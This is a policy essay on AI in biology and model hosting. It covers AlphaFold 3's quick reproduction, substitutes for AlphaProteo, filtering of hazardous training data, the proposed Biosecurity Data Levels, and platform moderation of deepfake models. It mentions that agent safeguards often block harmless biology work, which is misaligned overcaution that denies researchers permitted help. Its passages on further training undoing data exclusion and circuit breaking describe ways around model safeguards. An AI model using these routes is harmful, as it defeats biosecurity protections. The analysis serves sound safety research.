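Google DeepMind published the code and weights of AlphaFold 2, which predicts the structure of proteins, in 2021. Its successor, AlphaFold 3, also predicts how proteins bind to DNA, RNA and small molecules, which makes it much more useful for designing drugs. *Nature* published the AlphaFold 3 paper on 8 May 2024 with a detailed description of the method but no code. Scientists could use the model only through a website, AlphaFold Server. At first, the site allowed about ten predictions a day, barred commercial use and accepted only a short list of small molecules, so chemists could not test new compounds there.

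Within days, structural biologists were circulating an open letter to *Nature* that more than 1,000 people eventually signed. They objected that readers could not check the paper's claims or build on them, and that the journal had not applied its own rules on sharing code. Roland Dunbrack, who co-wrote the letter, had reviewed the paper and asked for the code without success. *Nature*'s editor-in-chief, Magdalena Skipper, replied that editors consider several factors when they decide about code, including possible biosecurity implications. On 13 May, Google DeepMind promised to release the code and weights for academic use within six months.

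It kept the promise with two days to spare, but other developers had not waited.

| Date in 2024 | Release | Days after launch | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 May | AlphaFold 3, paper and server | 0 | Non-commercial use on the website |
| 30 August | HelixFold3, from Baidu | 114 | Weights for non-commercial use |
| 9 September | Chai-1, from Chai Discovery | 124 | Weights for non-commercial use, and a website open to companies |
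| 11 November | AlphaFold 3, code and weights | 187 | Non-commercial use, with weights for academics on request |
| 17 November | Boltz-1, from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology | 193 | Weights and training code for any use |

The first downloadable model whose developers claimed comparable accuracy arrived 114 days after the launch and 73 days before the original became available. Companies that wanted a model they could retrain and use without restriction waited just over six months. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, described another reproduction, Protenix, in a technical report in January 2025. A group led from Columbia University released a preview of another, OpenFold3, in October 2025.

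How the copies compare with AlphaFold 3 depends on the test. On PoseBusters, a set of 428 structures in which a small molecule sits in a protein, Chai Discovery reported that Chai-1 placed the molecule correctly 77% of the time, against 76% for AlphaFold 3. The difference is about four structures and could easily be chance. But PoseBusters was well known by then, and a developer reporting on its own model has an incentive to choose a test on which the model does well.

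FoldBench, a benchmark that an academic group published in 2025, used newer structures that differ more from the training data, and AlphaFold 3 outperformed its reproductions. It placed about 65% of small molecules correctly, while HelixFold3, Chai-1, Boltz-1 and Protenix placed 50% to 55%. For pairs of proteins, the gap was narrower, at roughly 73% against 66% to 69%. For antibodies bound to their targets, the hardest of the three tasks, AlphaFold 3 succeeded in just under half the cases and the others in about a quarter to a third.

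The imitators reproduced most of the capability in four to six months but lagged for longer on the most difficult problems. The substitutes were good enough for most users. Someone whose project depended on antibodies would still have had a reason to want the original, which academics could request by November 2024.

The open models have since gained abilities that AlphaFold 3 never had. Boltz-2, released in June 2025, also estimates how strongly a small molecule binds to a protein. Drug developers usually need to know this as much as where the molecule binds. BoltzGen, released in October 2025, designs new proteins that attach to a chosen target. Both are free for any use.

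Some companies have restricted access to their newer models. Chai Discovery published Chai-1 but has offered its successor, Chai-2, which designs antibodies, only to selected partners. In February 2026 Isomorphic Labs, a drug company with the same parent as Google DeepMind, described a successor to AlphaFold 3 that it said was far more accurate on unfamiliar proteins. It released neither the model nor an account of how it works, so anyone trying to reproduce it lacks the kind of published method that imitators of AlphaFold 3 could follow.

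### What the AlphaFold 3 case can show

A quick reproduction was likely for three reasons. The paper explained the method in enough detail for a skilled team to rebuild it, most of the training data came from the Protein Data Bank, and a well-funded laboratory could afford the computing. Chai Discovery reported training its model on 128 processors for about a month. At $2 an hour per processor, that would cost less than $200,000, not counting salaries and failed attempts.

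Demand was also very high. Pharmaceutical companies would pay for such a model, and an academic group that reproduced it could expect thousands of users. A tool that predicts how one dangerous virus might change has far fewer potential users, so fewer people would spend months copying it. Four months is therefore closer to the shortest delay that restricting a biological tool is likely to cause than to a typical delay.

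The restriction probably added to the demand for copies. Google DeepMind's terms divided users into commercial and non-commercial, and Isomorphic Labs was using AlphaFold 3 to find drugs. Safety played a part too, since Google DeepMind consulted more than 50 specialists about the model, including some in biosecurity. But a rule against drug companies seems unlikely to stop a terrorist, and it gave every drug company a motive to support a substitute. A restriction designed for safety could let legitimate companies in after a check. That would leave much less reason to build a copy, so the restriction might last longer.

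The AlphaFold 3 case suggests that withholding a popular model's weights after publishing its method does not keep the capability scarce for long. It does not prove that controls on biological tools are futile, as some people claim. Nobody has reported an attempt to misuse AlphaFold 3 or any of its imitators, so there is no way to tell whether the server-only period prevented such attempts or the open versions made them easier. Predicting a structure is also several steps away from making anything dangerous.

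Villalobos and Atanasov found that the computing power and data used to train biological models grew quickly from 2017 to 2021 and more slowly afterwards. This slowdown would not have protected the original from imitation, because reproducing a field's leading models stays within imitators' budgets when those models stop growing so fast.

### AlphaProteo and its substitutes

Google DeepMind restricted another tool, AlphaProteo, more tightly. Announced in September 2024, AlphaProteo designs proteins that bind to a chosen target, such as a protein on the surface of a virus or a cancer cell. This time the company published laboratory results but not the code or a full description of the model. Bengio and colleagues describe the tool as restricted to select researchers. The company gave biosecurity as one of its reasons in this case, and said it would share the work in phases and take advice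 from outside experts.

According to a summary by Chan and colleagues, AlphaProteo's proteins bound to seven targets 3 to 300 times more strongly than proteins from earlier design methods. The share of designs that worked in the laboratory ranged from 9% to 88% across those targets, and none worked for an eighth.

No one has reproduced AlphaProteo the way Boltz-1 reproduced AlphaFold 3, because outsiders don't know exactly what to reproduce, but other methods achieve a similar goal. RFdiffusion, from the University of Washington, had been open since 2023, though AlphaProteo outperformed it. An academic group released BindCraft less than four weeks after Google DeepMind announced AlphaProteo, and reported success rates of 10% to 100% on its own targets, with an average of 46%. BindCraft runs AlphaFold 2 in reverse to search for a sequence that the model predicts will bind. Google DeepMind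 had published the weights of AlphaFold 2, so it supplied the main component of a substitute for AlphaProteo, which it later withheld.

The published results do not show that BindCraft is as good as AlphaProteo or better. The two groups mostly chose different targets, and some proteins are much easier to bind than others. The groups also made different numbers of designs and defined success differently. A fair comparison would give both tools the same targets and test the designs in the same laboratory. Outsiders cannot arrange this without access to AlphaProteo, so they have difficulty measuring how much capability is being withheld.

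BindCraft or BoltzGen may be enough for many purposes, since someone using either can get a protein that binds reasonably well after testing a modest number of designs. AlphaProteo's advantage would matter more to someone who needed very strong binding or could run only a few tests. Chan and colleagues also report that Claude has designed binders autonomously and that laboratory experiments confirmed them, so the ability is no longer limited to specialised models or the people who know how to run them.

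In this field, how tightly a tool is restricted does not closely match how dangerous it is. Bengio and colleagues contrast AlphaProteo, which is restricted, with an open-weight tool that researchers built specifically to generate toxins of one natural family. AlphaProteo designs binders, which are usually harmless and most often intended for medicines or diagnostic tests. It belongs to a large company with lawyers, a reputation to protect and the money to host it. The academics who built the toxin tool had none of these reasons to hold it back and several reasons to publish.

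### Why scientists publish their tools

The people who signed the letter to *Nature* had a strong case, because others should be able to test a scientific claim. When a model is available only on a website, outsiders can submit examples but cannot find out whether the model has learned a general rule or memorised structures close to those in the test. Checking takes thousands of runs, and often requires retraining the model without the suspicious examples. The website can also change or close, after which nobody can repeat the original experiment.

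Another argument for openness is fairness. Scientists have deposited structures in the Protein Data Bank for more than fifty years, mostly at public expense, and journals generally require anyone who publishes a structure to deposit it. A company that trains a model on this archive and keeps the model private has taken more from the shared resource than it has given back. Many academics felt this way about AlphaFold 3, whatever they thought of its safety.

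Researchers also have a career incentive to release their tools openly. Other scientists cite and adopt tools they can run, and universities and funders notice. Epoch AI treats a paper with more than 100 citations, or a code repository with more than 1,000 stars from users, as a sign that a model is notable. A group that restricts its tool therefore loses users, and also has to negotiate with journals and funders that expect openness.

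Reproducibility is a weaker argument for open release than its advocates sometimes claim. A qualified scientist needs the model, and perhaps the training data, to check a result, but not every anonymous visitor needs them. A journal can accept vetted access instead, as *Science* did in its arrangement with IBBIS, which screens people who ask for sensitive material. Google DeepMind's eventual terms for AlphaFold 3 also let academics examine the weights. Those terms did not satisfy people who wanted to build products or redistribute improved versions, but a developer could refuse such uses and still let scientists check the results.

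Restricting access still has a drawback for science, because the people best placed to find a flaw may be students or outsiders whom no committee would think to approve. A developer that decides who may examine its model can also turn away critics. Having a third party such as IBBIS make that decision reduces the risk, provided it is funded.

### How developers have answered calls for restriction

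In March 2024, before the argument over AlphaFold 3, a group of protein designers published voluntary commitments. More than 170 scientists went on to sign them, including David Baker, whose laboratory produced RFdiffusion. The signatories judged that the benefits of current protein design tools far outweighed the potential for harm. They promised to assess the risks of their work and to buy synthetic DNA only from companies that screen orders for dangerous sequences, but they did not promise to withhold their software.

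This answer moves the point of control from the design to the physical DNA, which has clear advantages. A design alone can't infect anyone, most laboratories buy their DNA from a limited number of suppliers, and a supplier can refuse an order whichever program produced the sequence. But much of this screening compares orders with known hazards, so it shares the weakness of the output filters that Feldman and colleagues criticise. Chan and colleagues warn that design tools can rewrite a harmful protein so that it keeps its function but no longer resembles the original. The software that the designers want to keep open therefore makes screening, the control they prefer, harder to operate unless suppliers improve it as fast as the design tools improve.

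Other developers have changed what they release. Google DeepMind published the predictions of AlphaMissense, a 2023 model that estimates whether a human mutation is likely to cause disease, but did not release the trained weights. Doctors and geneticists still get most of what they want, because they can look up any mutation in a table, while others cannot adapt the model to a different purpose. This approach works only when the useful answers can be listed in advance. The developers of Evo 2 and the open version of ESM3 released the weights but left certain viral sequences out of the training data.

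Only 2.5% of the models in Epoch AI's catalogue, about 30, come with a documented risk assessment, and 60% of those are frontier language models. That leaves about a dozen biology-specific models whose developers recorded that they had considered the risks before release. Some other developers may have considered the risks and found nothing worth recording. RAND plans to offer developers a calculator that estimates a tool's risk from its characteristics and intended form of release, and suggests voluntary safeguards. The calculator could help small groups without a biosecurity expert, but only if they use it and answer honestly.

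Many biological design tools are already public, so some of the practical control over their use has passed to the companies whose AI agents, such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, can operate them. NTI reports that some companies limit public access to agents for this kind of work, and its interviews suggest that the safeguards often block harmless projects. A biologist who can use a command line can download the same tools and run them without an agent.

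## Withholding hazardous training data

A developer who publishes a biological design tool for download can't control who uses it, but can choose its training data. A model trained without hazardous data should lack the abilities that data would have given it, so the developer wouldn't need to vet users or monitor requests.

A developer can leave hazardous data out of its own model's training, even if the data is public, but this affects only that model. The laboratory or database that holds the data can also refuse to supply it, which affects every model that someone might have trained on it, provided there is no copy elsewhere.

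### What the developers of Evo 2 and ESM3 left out

Evo 2 learns from DNA much as a language model learns from text, by predicting the next letter. In *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, Brixi, Durrant and colleagues describe training it on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA from all domains of life. They left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus, such as animals, plants and fungi) and kept those of viruses that infect bacteria. They had to exclude the genomes before training because they planned to publish the weights, code and training data.

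Their tests suggest that the exclusion worked. Evo 2 predicted the genomes of the excluded viruses poorly. Its scores did not correlate with laboratory measurements of how mutations affect proteins from human viruses, though it was competitive with leading protein models of its type on bacterial and human proteins. When testers tried to make it produce proteins from viruses that infect people, the results were effectively random.

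According to *Protein Set Transformer*, Evolutionary Scale removed viral sequences and select agents, the pathogens and toxins that the US government regulates most strictly, from the training data for the open version of ESM3. Excluding viral proteins noticeably reduced ESM3's performance on virus-related benchmarks, according to *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026).

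Both exclusions were broad. Evo 2's developers removed the viruses of cattle and wheat along with those of humans, so the model is also less useful to a scientist working on a livestock vaccine. A model built to study viruses has to be trained on them. *Protein Set Transformer* describes such a model, which its developers judged low-risk partly because only 0.2% of the viruses in its training data infect humans.

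### Filtering what a language model reads

A genome database usually records which organism each sequence came from, so a developer can fairly easily remove all the sequences from a group of viruses. Web text has no such labels, and a general language model is trained on hundreds of millions of documents. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a developer could still find and remove the hazardous documents.

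O'Brien and colleagues trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens of text. They left one model's data unfiltered. For the others, a program searched each document for terms associated with biological threats. More than 90% of documents contained fewer than two of these terms and went straight into the training data. The strictest version discarded the rest. In a milder version, a small AI classifier checked the flagged documents from the last phase of training and restored those that looked harmless, which roughly halved the share removed from that phase. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

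O'Brien and colleagues measured the effect with a public set of multiple-choice questions on biology that is related to biological threats but harmless in itself. Someone could score 46% on the original test by always picking the longest of the four answers, against 25% for random guessing. They therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a format in which the model could not compare the options. The filtered models scored near chance in that format, and their general knowledge and reasoning did not measurably decline.

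The filtered models also withstood the 10,000 steps of further training, more than ten times the number that safeguards added after training had withstood. The experiment ended there, so it does not show how much more training would fully restore the knowledge.

Further training on ordinary encyclopaedia text did not restore the knowledge either. The same training quickly undid circuit breaking, which is applied to an already trained model and disrupts how it processes dangerous material. A company that adapts an open model to its own documents could therefore accidentally remove circuit breaking, but would probably leave the effect of filtering intact.

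The filtered models could still use a document that contained the answers. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. Circuit breaking held up better than filtering on this test, and models with both defences resisted a wider range of attacks. No combination of defences withstood an attack that used both further training and supplied text.

O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the right document for the model could read it themselves, so the model may add little. This argument is reasonable for a single abstract but weaker for a model that can search the web, collect hundreds of papers and connect their findings, which a novice could not easily do. A company that hosts a filtered model can also benefit from the model's ability to use documents it is given, by keeping the sensitive knowledge in a separate database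 and connecting it only for vetted users.

The researchers also tried to strengthen the filter by training the models on false information about biological threats. This gave no clear benefit over filtering alone, and often increased the filtered models' scores on the hazardous questions. The researchers suspect the invented documents made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

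The experiment used small models by current standards. Even the unfiltered model scored only about 50% on the original test, and the questions measured factual knowledge, not the ability to plan or troubleshoot an experiment. A much larger model might infer some of the missing facts from the ordinary biology in its training data. By 2025, several leading developers had said they filtered their training data, but O'Brien and colleagues found that none had given precise details of what they removed, how much they removed, or how they checked the result.

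### Restoring what a developer excluded

Evo 2's developers warned that further training for a particular task might get round their exclusion of certain genomes, since those genomes remain in public databases. Bloomfield and colleagues, some of whom also propose data controls, later tested this. They report that further training on public data made Evo 2 better at predicting human viral sequences it had not seen and at recognising variants of the COVID-19 virus that escape immunity.

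The second improvement was modest. In the 2025 experiment by Black, Hanke and colleagues, the retrained model scored about 0.6 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This is far from the ability to design a virus, but it shows that the exclusion was partly reversible. One attempt cannot show how much of the lost ability a better-resourced group would recover.

GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* concludes that excluding hazardous data from training slows or deters adversaries but does not block them outright, and that language models may help people undo the exclusion. A developer's exclusion is hardest to undo when the missing data are hard to obtain, which depends on whoever holds the data.

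### Biosecurity Data Levels

In 1975, biologists met at Asilomar in California to agree on precautions for genetic engineering. At a conference for the fiftieth anniversary, more than 100 researchers endorsed controls on data to prevent harmful uses of AI. Bloomfield and colleagues then developed Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs), a scheme that sorts data into five levels according to what a model could learn from them. They published it in *Science* in February 2026 and described it further in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*. The name resembles that of laboratory biosafety levels, but the two scales do not correspond.

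| Level | Kind of data | Condition for access | Main protections |
|---|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | The vast majority of biological data | None | Optional monitoring |
| BDL-1 | Sequences and structures of viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed access | Logs of use, limits on bulk downloads, alerts for unusual activity |
| BDL-2 | Data on traits such as host range and stability, for virus families that could cause pandemics in animals | Accredited identity | Also hardware keys and hidden marks that help trace a leak |
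| BDL-3 | Data on traits such as transmissibility and immune evasion, for virus families likely to infect humans | Approval of the particular use | Also a secure research environment |
| BDL-4 | Data on variants with enhanced traits, from virus families that could cause human pandemics | Screening in advance | The strictest version of these measures |

Scientists using the secure environment send their code to the data, run it on isolated computers, and take away only results that someone has checked. OpenSAFELY in England already handles patients' health records this way. Bloomfield and colleagues want the environment to bar the export of raw weights from any model trained inside it on highly hazardous data, which would extend the control from data to weights.

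Some of the proposed protections are not ready. Hidden marks may not survive edits to a sequence, and keeping data permanently masked during research may be impossible, as Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge. Existing secure environments have not handled large AI training runs, which would need special computing clusters. Bloomfield and colleagues ask Congress to fund a shared platform so that small laboratories can comply.

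Bloomfield and colleagues would apply the rules only to new data, so almost everything that Evo 2's developers excluded from training would stay public.

### Why new measurements are easier to control

Public viral sequences are a poor chokepoint because thousands of people hold copies, another database can replace any that closes, and nobody can enforce a refusal to share them. New experimental data are at first held only by the laboratory that produced them, so it can decide who gets access before it releases any copies.

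Other groups may also find new measurements hard to reproduce. A genome sequence gives the order of the letters but not the effect of changing them. To find that out, a laboratory has to make many variants and measure how they behave, which takes equipment, trained staff and, for dangerous viruses, a containment facility. *Importance of Data in AI-Enabled Biological Models* (2026), a commentary on a US National Academies report, notes that good, well-curated datasets are scarce outside a few areas such as protein sequences and structures.

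Jaime Yassif of NTI also favours managing access to the very large datasets that laboratories will generate in the coming years, since developers will use them to train more powerful models than today's. A rule on new data would have little effect at first, but its coverage would grow. If the useful data in a field doubled every two years, a rule that began today would cover half of them after two years and three-quarters after four. The existing data would still be enough to train the models that people can train now.

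Effective controls on data could make it safer to share models. If the measurements needed to restore a dangerous ability to a filtered model stay in a secure environment, a developer can publish the model with less worry that others will add that data. Bloomfield and colleagues therefore argue that their scheme could support open-source development. They also expect common data standards to improve the material available to legitimate researchers.

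The advantage of withholding data will shrink if experiments get cheaper. GovAI describes companies connecting AI models to automated laboratories, so that a model can generate experimental data and learn from it. Someone with access to such a laboratory could produce a substitute for a restricted dataset. It would then be better to refuse people at the laboratory than at the database.

### How much a model depends on its data

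The scheme is based on the assumption that a model mainly gains abilities close to what its training data describe. The Evo 2 and ESM3 results support this for viral sequences, because models trained without them did badly on viruses. But sequences alone are only at BDL-1, and most of those that matter are already public. The highest levels cover measurements of how viruses behave, and the case for restricting these is mostly theoretical. The argument is that cells and organisms are so complex and noisy that a model would struggle to predict a trait such as transmissibility from the genome alone.

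Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that some models already predict viral fitness (roughly, how well a virus survives and multiplies) from sequences without such measurements. If larger models learn to generalise from sequences, restricting measurements will achieve less, and the levels will need revision. *Responsible AI in biotechnology* reports that some experts doubt that excluding pathogen data would greatly limit worrying abilities, because design methods often use unrelated or widely available data.

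A direct test would train the same model with and without a set of measurements and compare the results. Bloomfield and colleagues call for systematic experiments of this kind and describe their current list as hypotheses. Until someone runs these experiments, the case for restricting new measurements is plausible but much less certain than the case that leaving out viral genomes weakens a model.

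Developers also have reasons to resist excluding data. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) observes that the main option is to exclude large swathes of data, whereas the most competitive AI systems use all the data available. *Deep Ignorance* and Evo 2 suggest that the loss of capability can be confined to one subject, but that could still be enough to deter a developer whose customers work on that subject.

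### Who would classify the data

Developers now decide for themselves which data to leave out. Jassi Pannu, one of the scheme's proposers, told Axios (*AI's big biosecurity blind spot*, 2026) that there is no expert-backed guidance on which data pose meaningful risks, so some developers make their best guess.

She and her colleagues want Congress to create an independent Pathogen Data Board with experts in AI, biology, biosecurity, law and ethics. The board would write the rules and review the most worrying experiments itself. For other work, the lead scientist would classify the data before collecting them, and an institutional or regional committee would check that classification by a guaranteed deadline. A scientist who disagreed could appeal to a neutral body.

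These details respond to past failures. At the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), committees that control access to human genetic data can take months to decide on a request, and applicants have little chance of appeal. Many older biosafety rules bind only laboratories with government grants, so the proposed rules would also cover private companies. If Congress is slow to act, Bloomfield and colleagues want the NIH to start with its own grantees, which would leave private companies uncovered for a while.

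The hardest part is defining which data to restrict. Bloomfield and colleagues criticise existing research policies for asking scientists whether a result is "reasonably anticipated", which people will judge differently. Their own levels use the same phrase about what an AI system might learn, but they expect the board to replace it with objective rules that name virus families, traits and quantities of data. In a Lawfare interview, the proposers discussed how hard it is to classify data by the capability it gives a model instead of by pathogen. A list of pathogens is easier to apply, but it would restrict harmless measurements of a listed virus and miss hazardous measurements of an unlisted relative.

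Experts also disagree about how much data should be restricted. Yassif considers it an open question whether controls on data linked to human pathogens would be enough. Rosetta Commons (2025), a community of researchers who develop protein-design software, said in response to a US government request for views that it expected no consensus on the best way to reduce risk.

Even an imperfect classification could be useful for other controls. *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* proposes that developers who plan to train a model on sensitive biological data review the model's risks and benefits first. A board's list would be a clearer basis for deciding when to do this review than the developers' own judgement. The review could also lead to a different form of release, which would let the developer use the data and still keep the model safe.

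### Whether other countries would join

Open data cross borders freely, so one country can undo another's restrictions by publishing its own measurements. Bloomfield and colleagues accept that their scheme will work in the long run only if every nation with significant biological laboratories adopts similar rules. They expect negotiations to be difficult, but argue that no country benefits when dangerous AI capabilities spread.

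The United States could restrict much of this data on its own, before any treaty exists, by attaching conditions to NIH grants. According to PodRocket's *Why Data Governance Is the Key to AI Biosecurity*, which describes an interview with Pannu and Bloomfield, American laboratories generate most of the data that would fall into the high levels. But withholding the data would also give other governments a reason to fund their own experiments, and some of them could keep the results for themselves.

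*The time window before biological AI spreads* warns that proprietary or state-controlled datasets create uncertainty about models that outsiders cannot easily evaluate. An American restriction would hardly hinder a state weapons programme with its own laboratories. Withholding data would be more effective against individuals and small groups, who have computers but cannot make the measurements needed to produce the data themselves.

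### What vaccine and surveillance research would lose

Even if the scheme restricts very little data overall, it could greatly hinder some virologists. The host of The Cognitive Revolution's *Bioinfohazards* cites an estimate that it would affect about 1% of biological data, but that could include most of the work of a virologist who studies how influenza escapes immunity. She would need approval to use other people's measurements, and a reviewer would check her results before they left the secure environment. The same measurements help vaccine designers anticipate which variants will spread.

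*Responsible AI in biotechnology* cites the World Health Organization's view that sharing pathogen genomes is crucial for detecting and responding to epidemics and for tracking drug resistance. New genomes of human viruses would fall under BDL-1, which has controls similar to those of GISAID, where users already have to register, but with closer monitoring than GISAID's. Surveillance could probably continue under these rules if registration were quick and open to laboratories in every country. A slow or selective process would damage surveillance, because health agencies need to compare sequences within days.

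Pannu argued in the Axios interview that legitimate researchers should have access but that nobody should post the data where downloads can't be traced. Managed access can also make available data that scientists do not share at all. Judd (2026), in *Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy*, proposes managed access for American biological data in general, partly because the data are in separate, incompatible collections. A common system that checks users would make those collections more open than they are now.

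An outbreak is the most difficult case. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) considers what would have happened if the scheme had been in force in early 2020. Scientists shared the first genome of the virus openly on 10 January. Within weeks, laboratories around the world were measuring how its spike protein attaches to human cells, and Moderna and BioNTech were using such data to choose vaccine candidates. Many of these measurements might have been classified as BDL-3 or BDL-4.

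Bloomfield and colleagues anticipated this objection and would lift restrictions on pathogens that cause a significant and ongoing outbreak. But in January 2020, a panel would have had to decide before anyone knew that the virus would cause a pandemic. An automatic rule could avoid the wait, for example by exempting any new virus as soon as it had spread between people in two countries, but it would sometimes release data about a virus whose outbreak soon died out.

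Nobody could withdraw those data when the emergency ended. Researchers have already published large amounts of such data on the COVID-19 virus, and the scheme would not restrict what is already public. Each later outbreak would add public data on another virus that had proved able to spread among people.

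## Code libraries and hosting platforms: removal, registration and mirrors

People who publish software usually upload it to a hosting platform, where most users find and download it. GitHub, which belongs to Microsoft, is the main platform for code. Hugging Face hosts models and datasets of every kind, and Civitai specialises in models that generate images. These companies did not make most of the files on their sites, but they can refuse to host them, which makes them the closest thing to a chokepoint for software that its developer wants to share with everyone.

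Gorwa and Veale (2023) explain in *Moderating model marketplaces* why sites that host AI models are hard to police. A moderator can watch a video and decide whether it breaks a rule. A model can also contain forbidden material, but it is an open-ended tool as well, and the harm depends on what people do with it after downloading it.

### From house rules to account bans

A platform's mildest power is to set rules for what people may upload. GitHub's *Synthetic Media and AI Tools* bans projects meant for using AI to make sexual material involving minors, violent extremist propaganda, or sexually explicit media of people without their consent. It also bans projects that "encourage, promote, support, or suggest" such uses. GitHub considers how maintainers configure and market a project, what they write in the documentation, which sites they link to and what support they give. It can therefore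 treat two programs with nearly identical code differently if one is marketed to film editors and the other as a way to undress people in images. But a maintainer can keep a harmful tool online by describing it innocently.

GitHub is more lenient towards hacking tools. Its *Acceptable Use Policies* forbid content that directly supports active attacks, but only if it had "no implicit or explicit dual-use purpose prior to the abuse occurring". Neither page has a rule about biological software. To remove a dangerous design tool, GitHub would have to rely on a general clause, such as the one against unlawful content.

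Hugging Face requires uploaders to "take appropriate steps to minimise the risk" that others could use their files to generate child sexual exploitation material or pro-terror material, according to the policy text in *Hugging Face Content Policy* from ConductAtlas, a service that tracks such documents. The policy dates from April 2025 and was still current in August 2026.

Hosting platforms can also let authors require registration before download. Hugging Face's *Gated models* describes a system in which users must log in and share their username and email address. The author can add questions about a user's employer, country or purpose, and can block visitors whose internet address is in the European Union. By default the system approves every request automatically, so it gives the author a list of users but will hardly stop anyone who is willing to open an account.

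An author who wants to refuse people has to switch on manual approval. Hugging Face then passes each user's answers to the author, who has to judge whether they are true. A rejected user can't apply again from the same account. The author can revoke access at any time, but this only prevents further downloads. Organisations with a paid subscription can put several models behind one gate. According to Hugging Face's *Gating Group Collections*, a user approved once can open everything in the collection, "including future ones". If a laboratory used this option, somebody it had approved for a harmless model could also download a riskier one that it added later.

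A platform can also unrank a file, which makes it harder to find but leaves it available to anyone who has the link. Hugging Face's *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3* said in 2023 that when users flag a model as high-risk, the company considers lowering its visibility in feeds and the trending list, asking the author to gate it or make it private, or disabling access. ConductAtlas' *Account Suspension and Termination Authority* quotes the current policy, whose options include "Asking the relevant User for collaboration or modifications to the Content", "Unranking the Content", removing it, and suspending or terminating the account.

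GitHub's rules give it "full discretion" to remove content and to suspend or close accounts, and users can appeal. An account ban hurts a researcher who keeps all their work in one place far more than someone who opened the account to post a single file. Removal also misses copies the platform does not know about. GitHub users can make their own copies of a public project, called forks, which stay online if the original maintainer deletes the project.

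### How GitHub applied its rule on deepfakes

Among types of AI software, researchers have best measured how hosting platforms handle tools for making sexual deepfakes (realistic fake images or videos of real people). In 2019 the maker of DeepNude, which produced fake nude pictures of women, withdrew the program within days of it becoming widely known. Copies soon appeared on GitHub, which removed those it found.

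GitHub later drafted a specific rule and invited public comment on it in *A policy proposal on our approach to deepfake tools and responsible AI* (2024). The rule took effect after 30 days of comments. GitHub then told the maintainers of one project that it hoped they would keep their code public and open source "with a few modifications", and that it expected projects to stop linking to sites that distribute non-consensual intimate imagery. This was milder than removal, because the code stayed online but would no longer direct new users to a community that would help them misuse it.

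*How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026) describes how many members of a banned Reddit forum moved to a dedicated site, where people shared sexual deepfakes and learned to make them. A popular face-swapping project on GitHub directed its users to that site for technical support.

The rule did not remove all deepfake projects from GitHub. A search for "deepfake" a year later returned 7,200 projects, according to *The Malicious Technical Ecosystem* (2025), which asserts that most of them were for sexual content. That probably overstates the share, because the same search also finds programs that detect deepfakes. Some face-swapping projects forbid sexual use in their documentation but have no technical barrier to it. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) lists eight leading projects for swapping faces or cloning voices that were on GitHub in December 2025. Such tools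 have legitimate uses and can stay up under a rule based on stated purpose, so their presence doesn't show that GitHub failed to apply the rule.

### The Oxford count of deepfake models

*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025), a study from the Oxford Internet Institute, counted models built to depict identifiable individuals. Most are small add-on files that enable a general image model, such as Stable Diffusion or Flux, to reproduce one person's appearance.

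Hawkins and colleagues found 34,439 models tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai. Users had downloaded them 14.9 million times since the site opened in November 2022. Uploads were still growing when the count ended, with almost 2,400 new models in December 2024. They also hand-labelled a smaller set of fairly popular models from Civitai and Hugging Face. Of the 2,083 that depicted identifiable people, 96% depicted women. Not all the subjects were famous, and one had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

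According to model descriptions and online tutorials, making such a model took as few as 20 pictures, about 15 minutes and a graphics processor with 24 gigabytes of memory, which some gaming computers have. The researchers did not test these claims because, for ethical reasons, they did not make models or generate images. They also do not know how many downloads led to sexual pictures.

The tags give some indication of what users wanted. About 14.5% of the celebrity models were tagged "sexy", but only 0.2% were tagged "nude". Civitai prohibited suggestive depictions of real people, but it applied this rule to the pictures on display, not to what a model could produce, so an uploader could comply by advertising the model with an innocent portrait. Hugging Face's policy at the time went further and forbade content published without the consent of the people it represented. Only about 200 of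 the labelled models were on Hugging Face, compared with about 1,900 on Civitai. The stricter rule may have contributed to the difference, but people who make images also gather on Civitai, and the researchers examined about twice as many models there.

Civitai banned photorealistic depictions of minors, and Hawkins and colleagues found no models designed to produce them. The company reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models optimised for child sexual abuse material and removing 5 to 10 models a month. People who make such material usually share it in more restricted settings, so a search of public listings would miss most of it. Still, Civitai enforced this rule before publication but left many gaps in its rule on adult deepfakes, which suggests that much of the problem with adult deepfakes was a lack of will.

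Hawkins and colleagues recommend banning the most active uploaders. But 2,804 people had uploaded celebrity models, and one who had posted 975 accounted for less than 3% of the total. The 100 most popular models made up only about a tenth of downloads, so deleting just the best-known files would have left most of what people downloaded available.

### Payment companies and the ban on real people

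Civitai changed its rules when pressure from payment processors put its income at risk. It first stopped users from making money on content that showed real people and made that content harder to find (404 Media, *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*). These changes did not satisfy the processors, and the site lost card payments from 23 May 2025, after which users could not buy its internal currency or start new memberships (404 Media, *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*).

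On 22 May, Civitai announced that it would remove every model and image of a real person, sexual or not. The notice, *Policy Update* (2025), called the change "a requirement to continue conversations with specialist payment partners". 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* reports that the company also cited new laws in the United States and Europe. The ban closed the old loophole because moderators no longer had to guess whether an innocent-looking model was meant for making pornography. It also removed harmless models, including those of people who would have consented.

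A rival site, Tensor.Art, soon announced similar restrictions, also because of payment processors. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* concluded that the makers of such models were running out of easy places to host them. Payment companies are an effective chokepoint because there are few of them and nearly every commercial site needs one. They have less influence over a host that doesn't depend on such content for income, and none over people who share files for free.

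### Where the removed models went

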